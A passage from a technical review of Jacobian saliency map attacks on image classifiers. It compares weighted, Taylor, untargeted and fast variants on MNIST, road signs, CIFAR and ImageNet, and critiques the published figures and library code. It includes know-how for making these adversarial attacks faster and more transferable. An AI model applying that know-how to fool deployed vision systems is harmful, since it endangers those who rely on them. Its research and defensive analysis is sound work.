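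The weighted attacks therefore save no time in large batches, although more of the attempts succeed. They are faster on single images. A program could probably recover most of this speed advantage in batches by replacing each finished image with a new one, since the time would then depend on the average number of iterations instead of the slowest attempt.

### Retraining with adversarial images

Combey and colleagues also tested whether training on examples from these attacks could make a network harder to fool. For each attack, they added 20,000 successful MNIST examples (2,000 per class) to the 60,000 training images, trained a new network, and ran all three attacks on it. The new networks classified about 99.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.49% for the original network.

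Each cell gives the success rate and the mean L0 distance of the successful attempts:

| Source of the added images | Attacked with JSMA | Attacked with WJSMA | Attacked with TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 87.34% / 44.63 | 96.98% / 38.10 | 98.68% / 35.50 |
| JSMA | 77.94% / 54.48 | 84.79% / 52.66 | 85.08% / 52.83 |
| WJSMA | 77.61% / 56.29 | 90.05% / 52.72 | 92.01% / 52.18 |
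| TJSMA | 76.42% / 54.26 | 86.18% / 54.20 | 87.36% / 54.49 |

TJSMA still succeeded more often than JSMA on every retrained network, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Its advantage in mean L0 shrank from 9.1 components to 1.7 on the network trained with JSMA images and 4.1 on the one trained with WJSMA images. On the network trained with TJSMA images, TJSMA changed 0.2 more components than JSMA on average.

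Averaging over successes alone exaggerates this decline, because JSMA now fails on more than a fifth of its attempts. If each failure again counts as 112 changes, TJSMA still changes 5.5, 11.8 and 6.1 fewer components than JSMA on the three retrained networks, compared with 16.6 fewer on the original.

#### Which network resisted best

Combey and colleagues write that the networks trained with WJSMA and TJSMA images perform best from the defender's point of view. They then say that the JSMA-trained network has the lowest success rates and that the TJSMA-trained network is the most robust by L0. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the table only partly supports them.

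WJSMA and TJSMA succeed least often against the JSMA-trained network, but JSMA succeeds least often against the TJSMA-trained network. WJSMA and TJSMA change the most components on the TJSMA-trained network, while JSMA changes the most on the WJSMA-trained network. For a defender who expects the strongest of the three attacks, the JSMA-trained network is the best choice because the highest success rate against it is 85.08%. The WJSMA-trained network is the worst choice by this standard, with a highest success rate of 92.01%.

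The paper's overall summary doesn't match the table either. It reports that success rates fell by about 8 points and the number of iterations rose by about 26%. Averaged over the nine combinations, the table shows that success rates fell by about 10 points and mean L0, which is twice the number of iterations, rose by about 37%.

The ranking of the networks is uncertain because Combey and colleagues trained only one network with each set of images. JSMA's success rates on their two LeNet-5 networks trained without adversarial images differed by more than nine points, so differences of a few points between the retrained networks could come from variation between training runs. The researchers also didn't train a control network with 20,000 additional ordinary images, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversarial images and how much from the larger training set.

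#### Why this isn't adversarial training

According to the instructions for *probabilistic jsma*, the user builds this defence by attacking a trained network, adding the successful adversarial images to the dataset and training a new network on it. These images exploit the old network's weaknesses and do not change as the new network learns.

Adversarial training is usually more demanding because the program attacks the current version of the network throughout training and uses the new adversarial images to update its weights. The 2020 test used 20,000 stored images instead, and the attacker could compute a new Jacobian for the finished network and find weaknesses those images didn't cover. This probably helps explain why 85% of TJSMA's attempts succeeded even against the most resistant network.

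Full adversarial training with these attacks would have been slow but possible on MNIST. At the batch speed above, attacking all 60,000 training images once, with one target each, would take about 28 minutes, and 20 passes through the data would take more than nine hours. The retraining results do not come from such training, so they give little indication of how WJSMA and TJSMA would perform against a network trained that way.

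## Weighted attacks without a target class

Combey and colleagues also added probability weights to Wiyatno and Xu's two untargeted attacks. NT-WJSMA and NT-TJSMA are the weighted and Taylor versions of NT-JSMA, which lowers the score of the true class. M-WJSMA is the weighted version of M-JSMA, which picks a class and a direction in each iteration.

### Weighting the rivals of the true class

NT-WJSMA keeps the sign test of NT-JSMA and changes only β. For the true class y and a pair of components p and q,

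$$\alpha = \sum_{a \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_a}, \qquad \beta^W = \sum_{a \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{k \neq y} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_a}$$

When the attack raises components, the score is |α| · β^W if α ≤ 0 and β^W ≥ 0, and zero otherwise. A pair scores well if raising it lowers the output for the true class and raises the outputs for wrong classes that already have relatively high probabilities. Combey and colleagues describe the weights as a penalty on choosing an improbable class as the new target.

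The effect is easiest to see with many classes. Suppose a network that distinguishes 43 road signs gives the true sign a probability of 0.90, one similar sign 0.09, and the other 41 signs 0.01 between them. The attacker can brighten pixel G or pixel H:

| Pixel | Z of the true sign | Z of the similar sign | Z of each other sign | NT-JSMA score | NT-WJSMA score | Rise in log odds of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
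| G | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| H | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.001 | 1.01 |

NT-JSMA picks H, because 41 tiny increases in hopeless classes add up to 4.1. NT-WJSMA picks G. The last column supports the weighted choice. It gives the rate at which the pixel raises the logarithm of (1 − F_y)/F_y, the odds that the network is wrong. For a single component the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \log \frac{1 - F_y}{F_y} = \frac{\beta^W_i}{1 - F_y} - \alpha_i$$

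so any component that passes the weighted sign test makes an error more likely, at least to first order. The factor 1 − F_y is the same for all components and has no effect on how NT-WJSMA ranks them.

NT-TJSMA multiplies every derivative in α and β^W by 1 − x_a, the amount the component can still increase, as the targeted Taylor attack does.

Combey and colleagues also define both attacks for probabilities, by replacing Z with F in the derivatives. This applies the weights twice, because the derivatives of the probabilities already contain them. A wrong class with probability 0.09 counts nine times as much as one with probability 0.01 when the attack uses logits, but 81 times as much when it uses probabilities, so the map then depends almost entirely on the most probable wrong class. The sign test, which is redundant in NT-JSMA with probabilities, is no longer redundant here, because a component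 can fail it by lowering the probability of the leading wrong class while raising those of several less probable ones.

The published pseudocode for the untargeted attacks has an error in its loop condition. The loop continues while the predicted class differs from t, as in the targeted attack, but t now stands for the true class, so the loop would never run on a correctly classified image.

### The maximal weighted attack

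In each iteration, M-WJSMA computes the weighted targeted scores for every wrong class and the weighted untargeted score for the true class, for both raising and lowering pairs of input components. It picks the pair with the best score overall and sets both components to 1 if the score came from a raising map, or to 0 if it came from a lowering map.

Combey and colleagues also define a maximal Taylor attack, M-TJSMA, but left it out of their experiments to keep the code simpler. The weighted map uses the same formula in both directions, so a program only has to search for the best pair under either sign condition, whereas the Taylor map needs a different range factor for each direction. They add that M-WJSMA already gave satisfactory results. Convenience explains the omission, which is not evidence of how well M-TJSMA would work. The range factor could matter more here than in the other attacks,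 since an attack that can both raise and lower pixels can waste changes on lowering nearly black ones, as M-JSMA did in the five-component toy example.

The pseudocode for M-WJSMA also excludes from the start every component that is exactly 0 or 1. This avoids iterations that change nothing, such as lowering a black pixel, but it prevents the attack from raising that pixel. The loss is probably small on colour photographs. On handwritten digits, a program that followed the pseudocode literally could not change any of the black background and could only alter the grey edges of the strokes. Combey and colleagues tested M-WJSMA only on road signs.

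### A mismatch of scale between the maps

M-WJSMA compares scores from maps whose weights have different totals. The derivation below comes from the formulas, and Combey and colleagues don't discuss it.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival class has the remaining 0.01. A map aimed at the rival includes the true class among the non-target classes, so the true class's gradient enters β^W with a weight of 0.99. The untargeted map leaves the true class out of β^W, and the remaining weights add up to 0.01. If a pixel lowers the true logit at a rate of a and raises the rival's logit at a rate of b, its score is 0.99ab in the map aimed at the rival, which is 99 times its score of 0.01ab in the untargeted map.

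With more rivals the comparison is less simple, but there is still a bound. For any pair, write g for the largest response among the wrong classes' logits. When the true class has more than half the probability, the untargeted score can beat the best targeted score for that pair only if

$$\frac{g}{|\alpha|} \ge \frac{2F_y - 1}{1 - F_y}$$

For the untargeted map to outscore the targeted maps at F_y = 0.99, some rival class's logit has to respond at least 98 times as strongly as the true class's. The factor is 8 at F_y = 0.90 and 2 at 0.75. If only two classes compete, the untargeted map can't outscore the targeted one until the two classes' probabilities are equal, and at that point the attack succeeds anyway. M-WJSMA is therefore mostly a targeted attack that can change its target in every iteration.

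This would do no harm if the targeted maps led to sensible targets, but WJSMA weights only the gradients of the non-target classes, not the target's own gradient. In an attack on one fixed target, weighting the target's gradient would multiply every score by the same number and change nothing. When an attack compares different targets, however, the score without this weight does not reflect how far behind a target is.

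Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.99, the runner-up 0.009, and a third class 0.00001. Pixel G again has gradients of −1 for the true class and 2 for the runner-up. Pixel K has gradients of −1 for the true class and 3 for the third class. G scores 1.98 on the map for the runner-up and 0.018 on the untargeted map. K scores 2.97 on the map for the third class, so M-WJSMA picks K. But the runner-up's logit is 4.7 below the true class's, and the third class's is 11.5 below. Pixels like G close the runner-up's gap by 3 per unit of change, and pixels like K close the third class's gap by 4, so reaching the third class through pixels like K takes almost twice as much total change.

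One remedy would be to multiply each class's score by that class's probability. G would then score 0.0178 on both the targeted and the untargeted map, and K would score 0.00003. Combey and colleagues didn't test this correction. The version of M-WJSMA that uses probabilities already avoids improbable targets, because the derivative of a class's probability is proportional to that probability, but its targeted and untargeted maps still don't match.

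### Road signs with full access to the network

Combey and colleagues tested the untargeted attacks on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs in 43 classes, using colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Their network had two convolutional layers and classified 95.83% of the test images correctly. The attacks could change up to 3.7% of the components, which again allows 56 iterations, or 112 components. Each attack stopped as soon as the network mislabelled the image.

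| Attack | Success rate | Mean L0 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| NT-WJSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| NT-TJSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| M-JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| M-WJSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |

(CW L0 changed fewer components than any of these attacks but took far longer.)

The paper's stated sample is the first 1,000 test images, but all the success rates correspond to whole numbers of images out of 960. The rates therefore apparently exclude about 40 images that the network already got wrong. If so, NT-JSMA failed on 83 images, NT-WJSMA on 45, NT-TJSMA on 30, M-JSMA on 15 and M-WJSMA on 6.

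The weights reduced the mean L0 distance of NT-JSMA by 15%, the same as in the targeted test on digits. They did not appear more useful with 43 classes than with ten, although the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure. The range factor reduced the distance by another 10%, compared with 7% for targeted attacks on digits and 4% on CIFAR-10.

M-WJSMA has the highest success rate and the lowest L0, but its lead over NT-TJSMA is narrow. It fooled the network on 24 more images and changed 0.34 fewer components on average, but took nine and a half times as long. An attacker could get nearly all of that benefit by running NT-TJSMA first and then M-WJSMA only on the 30 failures. At M-WJSMA's estimated speed, this would take at most about 2,000 seconds, a third of the time M-WJSMA takes on all the images, and would fail on at most six images.

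When Combey and colleagues ran NT-TJSMA without a limit on the number of components, it succeeded on every image from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every component by the same amount ε in one step. NT-TJSMA had the smaller L1 distance (the total amount of change) on all three datasets. They write that its L2 distances were smaller too, but on CIFAR-10 the gradient sign method had the smaller L2 distance, 2.74 against 2.93. The comparison on GTSRB's road signs is also lopsided, because the gradient sign method was reported at ε = 0.9, which drives most components to one end of the range. Its L1 distance of 1,522, against 15 for NT-TJSMA, is therefore a poor guide to how much change a smaller ε would need.

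#### Where the fivefold speed-up comes from

Combey and colleagues report that NT-TJSMA was up to 5.4 times as fast as NT-JSMA. The success rates and L0 distances allow an estimate of how much of this speedup comes from fewer iterations. A successful attack takes one iteration for every two components it changes, and a failed one presumably runs for all 56. For NT-JSMA, 877 successes at 10.3 iterations and 83 failures at 56 add up to about 13,700 iterations, or 14.3 per image.

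| Attack | Estimated iterations per image | Estimated seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA | 14.3 | 0.26 |
| NT-WJSMA | 11.0 | 0.07 |
| NT-TJSMA | 9.4 | 0.07 |
| M-JSMA | 10.2 | 0.76 |
| M-WJSMA | 8.1 | 0.81 |

Fewer iterations alone would make NT-TJSMA about 1.5 times as fast as NT-JSMA. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the time per iteration, which the weights should hardly affect. They made no visible difference to it in the targeted attacks on digits, and M-WJSMA's iterations were only about 7% slower than M-JSMA's. Only NT-JSMA's iterations were unusually slow. At the speed per iteration of its weighted versions, it would have finished in about 990 seconds instead of 3,604.

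A difference in batch size could produce such a gap, since batching sped up the attacks on digits by even more. The released code, *probabilistic jsma*, lets the user set the batch size, and Combey and colleagues don't report the batch size or hardware they used for the road-sign test. But the times of NT-WJSMA and NT-TJSMA differ by about as much as their iteration counts, which suggests that at least these two attacks ran one image at a time, because in large batches they would have taken nearly equal times.

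The timing is also consistent with a loop that failed to stop early. If NT-JSMA had run for all 56 iterations on each of the 960 images, each iteration would have taken 0.067 seconds, close to the 0.07 of its weighted versions. A loop can keep running without changing more components, as the batch loop in CleverHans does for images that are already finished. The released code also has an option that forces an attack to continue to the last iteration, but that can't be the cause because it would also have raised the L0 distance to the limit.

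The way the program computes derivatives may also explain the extra time. The CleverHans code computes a separate gradient for each class, which means 43 per iteration here. An untargeted map needs only two, one for the true class and one for the weighted or unweighted sum of the rest. If the weighted attacks used that shortcut and NT-JSMA did not, NT-JSMA's iterations would be slower. All three explanations are guesses, but in each the extra time comes from the program or the set-up, so the test supports a speed-up of at most about 1.5 for the Taylor map itself.

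### Fooling a network through a substitute

In a second experiment, the attacker can only submit images to the network and see the predicted labels. Combey and colleagues therefore used Jacobian-based dataset augmentation to train a substitute, a second network that imitates the first, and attacked the substitute. In this method, the attacker gets labels for some images from the real network, trains the substitute on them, shifts the images in directions to which the substitute is sensitive, and gets labels for the shifted images. The released code does this for six rounds by default. After training, the attacker no longer needs access to the real network. The substitute had three convolutional layers, so its design differed from the real network's.

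Each attack changed a fixed share of the components, from 1% (about 30) to 5% (about 150), rather than stopping at the first wrong label, because an image that only just fools the substitute will often fail to fool the real network. Sheatsley and colleagues suspected this was why so few of their altered road signs fooled a second network. Their attack was also targeted, though, so the stopping rule may not be the only reason.

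The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each network. Z and F show whether the map used logits or probabilities.

| Attack | Substitute, 1% | Substitute, 3% | Substitute, 5% | Real network, 1% | Real network, 3% | Real network, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA, Z | 65.9 | 88.5 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| NT-WJSMA, Z | 75.4 | 95.5 | 98.7 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 73.6 |
| NT-TJSMA, Z | 78.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 48.2 | 70.2 | 77.9 |
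| M-JSMA, Z | 37.0 | 68.9 | 83.5 | 31.8 | 58.8 | 72.7 |
| M-WJSMA, Z | 40.7 | 67.4 | 79.5 | 34.2 | 59.2 | 68.4 |
| NT-JSMA, F | 75.3 | 94.4 | 98.5 | 48.1 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| NT-WJSMA, F | 77.1 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 44.8 | 64.1 | 71.1 |
| NT-TJSMA, F | 80.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 50.3 | 70.7 | 77.2 |
| M-JSMA, F | 77.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 45.4 | 64.5 | 72.3 |
| M-WJSMA, F | 77.4 | 99.2 | 100 | 43.4 | 65.3 | 72.1 |

With logits, the weights help NT-JSMA on both networks. But in the earlier comparison, switching plain NT-JSMA from logits to probabilities brought nearly the same gain on the substitute and a larger one on the real network. An attacker who already uses probabilities has little reason to add the weights. With probabilities, the weights raised success on the substitute by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points across the five budgets but lowered it on the real network by 3.3 to 6.4 points.

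The double weighting may have caused that loss. It concentrates the attack on the substitute's leading wrong class, and the real network may have a different one. NT-JSMA with probabilities pushes down the true class regardless of which other class gains, so it depends less on the two networks ranking the wrong classes similarly.

Adding the range factor to the weighted attacks still raised their success on the real network, by 1.7 to 4.3 points with logits and by 5.5 to 7.3 points with probabilities. This is plausible because every attack changes the same number of components here, and the Taylor map gives higher scores to those that can move furthest. The input to the real network therefore changes more in total, whatever that network's gradients are. The probability version of NT-TJSMA beat the best simple alternative, NT-JSMA with probabilities, by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. Combey and colleagues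 recommend this version for attacks through a substitute, and the figures support that, although the logit version did slightly better on the real network at the two largest budgets.

#### Why the maximal attacks do badly with logits

M-JSMA and M-WJSMA were the strongest attacks when they had full access to the network, but with logits they were by far the weakest on the substitute. It is unclear whether the white-box attacks used maps based on logits or probabilities, and the evidence from their success rates is mixed. The weights added four percentage points to NT-JSMA's success, which resembles the logit rows of the substitute test at similar budgets, but M-JSMA's 98.44% success rate resembles the probability rows.

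Both maximal logit attacks could be weak partly because they don't account for a target's probability. They can make changes that favor any of the 42 wrong classes, including ones they have almost no chance of reaching. Wiyatno and Xu found that using logits made M-JSMA only modestly worse, but their datasets had ten classes.

The fixed number of changes may add to the problem for M-WJSMA. Once the substitute predicts a wrong class with high confidence, that class carries most of the weight in the maps for the other targets. These maps then favour changes that lower its score, and the substitute may return to predicting the true class. NT-WJSMA with logits instead keeps raising the leading wrong class. Consistent with this explanation, M-WJSMA fooled the substitute more often than M-JSMA when it changed 1% or 2% of the components, but less often from 3% upwards, where more of the run takes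 place after the first error.

#### Success on the substitute is a poor guide

At the 5% budget, M-JSMA fooled the substitute on every image with probabilities and on 83.5% with logits. On the real network, the two versions did about equally well, at 72.3% and 72.7%. The logit version must have either found many changes that fooled the real network but not the substitute, or damaged the images enough to cause errors. Combey and colleagues didn't include a control that changed the same number of randomly chosen components, which would show how much of the transfer comes from general damage.

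They also trained only one substitute for one real network. With about 1,000 images, chance could explain differences of a point or two between attacks. The Taylor attack has a small lead over plain NT-JSMA with probabilities at all five budgets, but these are not five independent tests, because a greedy attack makes the same first changes whatever its budget. The loss from double weighting is large enough to be more credible, at least for this pair of networks.

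## Running time and image size

The weights and the range factor reduce the number of iterations an attack needs, but they don't make each iteration faster. The time per iteration depends on the size of the image and, in many implementations, on the number of classes. This is probably why nearly all measurements have used images of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels.

### What one iteration costs

Each iteration starts with backward passes. A backward pass works back through the network from one output number, such as a logit, to compute its derivative with respect to every input component. Filling in the Jacobian usually takes one backward pass per class, which means 10 passes for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet.

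Like the untargeted attacks, JSMA and WJSMA could use two passes, one for the target's logit and one for the sum of the others, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For WJSMA, the program would multiply each of the other logits by its current probability before summing, treating those probabilities as constants. M-JSMA needs every class's derivatives because it compares the classes.

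The program then scores each pair with two additions, a multiplication and a sign test. The number of classes doesn't affect this work because the program has already combined the non-target classes into one β per component. M-JSMA is again the exception, since Wiyatno and Xu loop over every pair and every class. A 32 × 32 colour image with 43 possible road signs therefore requires about 203 million scores per iteration. M-TJSMA would have to score each combination of pair and class twice, once per direction, because of its range factor.

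Gao and colleagues give the running time of JSMA as O(M² × N), where M is the number of pixels and N is the number of classes. That is right for M-JSMA but too high for JSMA and WJSMA, which take time proportional to M² to search the pixel pairs, plus at most N backward passes.

Their own timings fit the lower estimate better. Untargeted JSMA took 11,769 microseconds per image with ten classes and 61,166 with a hundred, which is 5.2 times as long rather than ten times. If the time is a fixed amount plus an amount per class, these figures imply about 6,300 microseconds plus 550 per class. The class-by-class derivatives would then take 90% of the time on the hundred-class dataset, and two backward passes could replace them. However, two measurements can't test this split, and they come from different networks.

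### Pairs and memory

Most programs store each score as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes. They fill a square table with one row and one column per component, so every pair appears twice.

| Image | Components | Pairs | Square table | Each pair stored once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey (MNIST) | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB | 1.2 MB |
| 32 × 32, colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 38 MB | 19 MB |
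| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 91 GB | 45 GB |
| 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 36.0 billion | 288 GB | 144 GB |

Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies the number of pairs by 16. If the distortion budget is a fixed share of the components, the doubling also allows four times as many iterations, so a failed attack scores 64 times as many pairs in total.

Gao and colleagues report that JSMA and WJSMA could not run on ImageNet for lack of memory. They used 224 × 224 images and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, which could not have held even the half-size table. Carlini and Wagner used 299 × 299 images and estimated the work at 2³⁶ per step, which is about the number of entries in the square table.

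However, a program can avoid storing the whole table by scoring a thousand rows at a time and keeping only the best pair so far. This takes about 0.6 GB of memory for a 224 × 224 image. Scoring all 11.3 billion pairs requires roughly 60 billion simple operations, which take 0.06 seconds at a trillion operations per second, a modest rate for a modern graphics processor. An attack that changes 196 components, as in Gao and colleagues' ImageNet test, has 98 iterations, so scoring would take about six seconds per image. That is too slow for all 50,000 validation images but fast enough for a sample of a thousand.

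### An exact shortcut for logits

When the saliency map uses probabilities, the attack can take the two components with the largest derivatives. The logit map also has a shortcut that always finds the best pair, but its speed depends on the network. The following derivation comes from the formulas, and none of the library code described below uses it.

Say that component r beats component q if raising r increases the target's logit at least as much and the other logits no more. Suppose two different components beat q. Whatever q's partner is, at least one of the two is not that partner, and the attack can swap q for it without lowering the pair's score. The search can therefore discard every component that at least two others beat. (Identical components need a tie-breaking rule, or they would eliminate each other.)

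In the five-component toy classifier, with class 2 as the target, components 1 and 3 both beat components 4 and 5, so the search can drop 4 and 5 and score three pairs instead of ten. It still finds the pair 1 and 2.

To find the survivors, a program sorts the components by α and goes through the list once, storing the two lowest values of β so far. If α and β were unrelated, about 24 of the 150,528 components in a 224 × 224 image would survive on average, leaving roughly 300 pairs. In real networks, pixels that raise the target's logit often raise other logits too, so more components would survive, and in the worst case all of them would. The same argument applies to WJSMA and TJSMA, which also multiply two sums. M-JSMA would have to repeat the sort for each class and direction.

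### What the libraries run

Most of the common attack libraries run the full pair search. The 2019 version of CleverHans makes one backward pass per class and then builds a complete square table for each image in the batch. For a batch of 1,000 images, each set of tables takes up 2.5 GB for digits and 38 GB for CIFAR-10, and the code uses several such sets in each iteration. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner made an earlier version of the code 50 times as fast without affecting its accuracy.

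torchattacks, a library for the PyTorch framework, also makes one backward pass per class and builds full tables, but it handles one image at a time. Its default mode needs some care. A comment in the code claims that JSMA can't run untargeted because it has no loss function, which NT-JSMA disproves. If the user doesn't choose a target, the program adds one to the true label and takes the remainder after division by ten. This gives every image a fixed, arbitrary target, and on a dataset with 100 classes it can only ever choose one of the first ten. Anyone who reports these runs as an untargeted JSMA makes the attack look weaker than it is.

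MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's MindSpore framework, also uses a full search in its attack. The code, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma* (2019), doesn't exclude the diagonal of the table, so it can pair a component with itself. The attack then changes one component instead of two, which does little harm but means that the L0 distance is no longer twice the number of iterations. The program sets no limit on distortion and by default stops after 1,000 iterations, enough to change every pixel of a digit.

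All three programs also waste time when no pair passes the sign test. Every score in the table is then zero, and the function that finds the largest score normally returns the first entry, which pairs the top-left component with itself. The program raises that component to its maximum and often repeats this choice until it reaches the iteration limit.

advertorch, another PyTorch library, lists Algorithms 1 and 3 of the 2015 paper's first version in its documentation. These are the general loop and the pair search, so it probably scores all pairs too.

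The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox takes a shortcut by picking components directly from the target's gradient, as the user HIT1180300227 noticed in *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*. Another participant, beat-buesser, agreed that the code leaves out the terms for the other classes and suggested that they might be negligible in many applications. HIT1180300227 had found that the attack still cut an intrusion detector's accuracy from 90% to 20%.

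The toolbox's shortcut of leaving out the other classes changes nothing when the network outputs probabilities, because β = −α. With logits, however, leaving them out means the attack can pick pixels that raise the current class's logit faster than the target's. Two papers that report results for "JSMA" may therefore have tested different attacks.

### FastJSMA step by step

Gao and colleagues designed FastJSMA in 2025 to avoid both computing the full Jacobian and searching through pairs of pixels. It is untargeted and uses artificial labels. A label is normally a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, and the training loss measures how far the network's output is from it. FastJSMA makes an artificial label by changing some entries in the network's own output, so the gradient of the loss shows how the pixels affect the corresponding classes.

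Write y for the class the network currently predicts, a for a candidate wrong class and N for the number of classes. The attack then works as follows:

1. Make a suppression label by subtracting 1 from the output for y and adding √N to the output for a. The gradient of the loss for this label is g⁻.
2. Make an excitation label by subtracting 1 from the output for y and adding 1 to the output for every other class. The gradient for this label is g⁺.
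3. Divide each gradient by the average size of its entries, then multiply g⁻ by N.
4. Add the two results to get one score per pixel.
5. Discard pixels whose score is below a threshold and change the highest-ranked ones that remain.
6. Repeat this for about √N candidate classes, starting with the most probable, and stop at the first image that the network misclassifies. If every candidate fails, try once more without one.

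The paper gives no value for the threshold and doesn't name the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the gradients would be

$$g^- = \nabla \log F_y - \sqrt{N}\,\nabla \log F_a, \qquad g^+ = \nabla \log F_y - \sum_{k \neq y} \nabla \log F_k$$

g⁻ then ranks pixels exactly as NT-JSMA does with probabilities when there is no candidate class. If there is one, the candidate's term dominates as long as the network is confident, because changing any pixel barely changes log F_y when F_y is close to one. Each attempt is then close to JSMA+F aimed at the candidate, so FastJSMA differs less from the older attacks than it appears to.

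Gao and colleagues' score only approximates JSMA's. They call the two "mathematically equivalent", but a sum doesn't always rank pixels in the same order as a product. A sum also has no sign test, so a large enough benefit in one term can outweigh harm in the other. On ImageNet, step 3 makes the suppression term 1,000 times as large as the excitation term on average, so g⁺ has little effect on the ranking except between nearly tied pixels.

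### The 2025 tests

Gao and colleagues ran the attacks on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, using separately trained networks for each dataset. Every attack could change eight pixels in each CIFAR image and 196 in each ImageNet image. The random attack picks its pixels by chance.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Microseconds per image | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 7.55% | 3 | 1.42 |
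| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | WJSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 15.31% | 3 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | Untargeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61,166 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | WJSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 | 1.75 |
| ImageNet | Random | 2.97% | 8 | 7.78 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 | 9.19 |

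FastJSMA matched untargeted JSMA's success rate and ran 35 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Several differences between the programs contribute to this gap. JSMA recomputes its derivatives after every pair, or four times for eight changes. Gao and colleagues write that FastJSMA changes one pixel per iteration, but its running time rose by at most 29% between 2 and 50 changed pixels, so it seems to compute its gradients once per candidate and change all the pixels together. The timings also suggest that the JSMA program made a backward pass for every class. If so, a version with two passes would have been a faster baseline.

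FastJSMA also gets more attempts than JSMA. With a single candidate class, it succeeded on 35.2% of CIFAR-10 images, well below JSMA, and it needed up to ten candidates to match JSMA's rate. Gao and colleagues didn't compare it with the obvious alternative, the plain gradient of the current class's probability with the same number of attempts.

The ImageNet result shows that a saliency attack of this kind can run on large images, but Gao and colleagues ran no other JSMA variant for comparison. They give the ImageNet budget as 0.78% of the image, the same share as eight pixels of a 32 × 32 image, but 196 pixels are only 0.39% of a 224 × 224 image. "Pixel" probably means a single color component here, because changing eight components by half the range each gives an L2 distance of 1.41, almost exactly that of the random attack. The shares would then be 0.26% for the 32 × 32 image and 0.13%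 for the 224 × 224 image.

#### Figures that don't fit together

The random attack's success rates are hard to explain. Gao and colleagues define success as the share of all tested images that the network misclassifies after the attack. A standard ResNet-18 misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation images without any attack, so the random attack should score at least that much, but its reported rate is 2.97%. Gao and colleagues may have left out the images that were already misclassified, at least on ImageNet, but they don't mention this.

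Some FastJSMA results also differ within the paper. The same CIFAR-10 run, with the same success rate and time, has an L2 distance of 1.53 in the main comparison and 1.66 in a test of the separate gradients. FastJSMA with ten candidates takes 339 microseconds per image in both, but 417 microseconds in a test of how many candidates to try.

In the test of the separate gradients, g⁻ alone succeeded on 35.75% of images and g⁺ alone on 30.66%. Gao and colleagues conclude that suppressing the current class matters more than exciting the others. But g⁺ doesn't depend on the candidate class, so all ten attempts with g⁺ alone should change the same pixels, while the ten attempts with g⁻ alone can change different ones. Using either gradient alone took about 30% longer than using both. The extra attempts after failures may explain part of this, though computing only one gradient should have saved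 time.

The paper's survey of earlier work is unreliable on other JSMA variants. For "JSMA++", it cites a paper on whether adversarial examples transfer between networks, and for "Adaptive JSMA", it cites HopSkipJump, an attack that needs no gradients from the network. The AJSMA of Sheatsley and colleagues is a different method.

#### A second measurement of the weights

Another group can use the WJSMA rows to check the claim that probability weights help. WJSMA's lead of six to eight percentage points over untargeted JSMA is too large to be chance with 10,000 test images per dataset. Images that were already misclassified can't explain it either, because they were the same for both attacks. WJSMA also had an 18% to 20% smaller mean L2 distance and took 27% less time on CIFAR-10 and 17% less on CIFAR-100. Both differences would follow if the attacks stop at the first wrong label and WJSMA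 reaches one sooner.

The gain is similar to the 9.5 points that the weights added to NT-JSMA with logits when Combey and colleagues attacked their substitute road-sign network at the 1% budget. It supports the direction of the 2020 results on a newer kind of network and with far fewer changes, but it doesn't confirm the size of the targeted gains. Gao and colleagues label only JSMA as untargeted and don't explain how they ran WJSMA. If they gave WJSMA a fixed target, it beat JSMA despite having a harder task.

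It is also unclear which version of JSMA they ran, and this matters more. They define the map with probabilities, but many implementations use logits. If the baseline used logits, the result repeats Combey and colleagues' earlier comparison. If it used probabilities, the weighted product beat a map that already contains the weights, which would contradict the road-sign test, where the two hardly differed.

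## Comparison with other sparse attacks

The comparisons so far are mostly within the JSMA family. Other attacks also try to change as little of an image as possible, but they search differently, and some limit the number of changed pixels instead of changed components. Thirty changed components can lie in anywhere from 10 to 30 pixels, so an attack that changes fewer components than another may change more pixels.

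### CW L0

CW L0, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, works in the opposite direction from JSMA. It starts from an altered image that already fools the network and takes changes away. In principle it solves

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_0 + c\,f(x+r), \qquad f(x+r) = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{k \neq t} Z_k(x+r) - Z_t(x+r)\Big)$$

where r is the change to the image x, the first term counts the changed components, and f falls to zero once no other logit exceeds the target's. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

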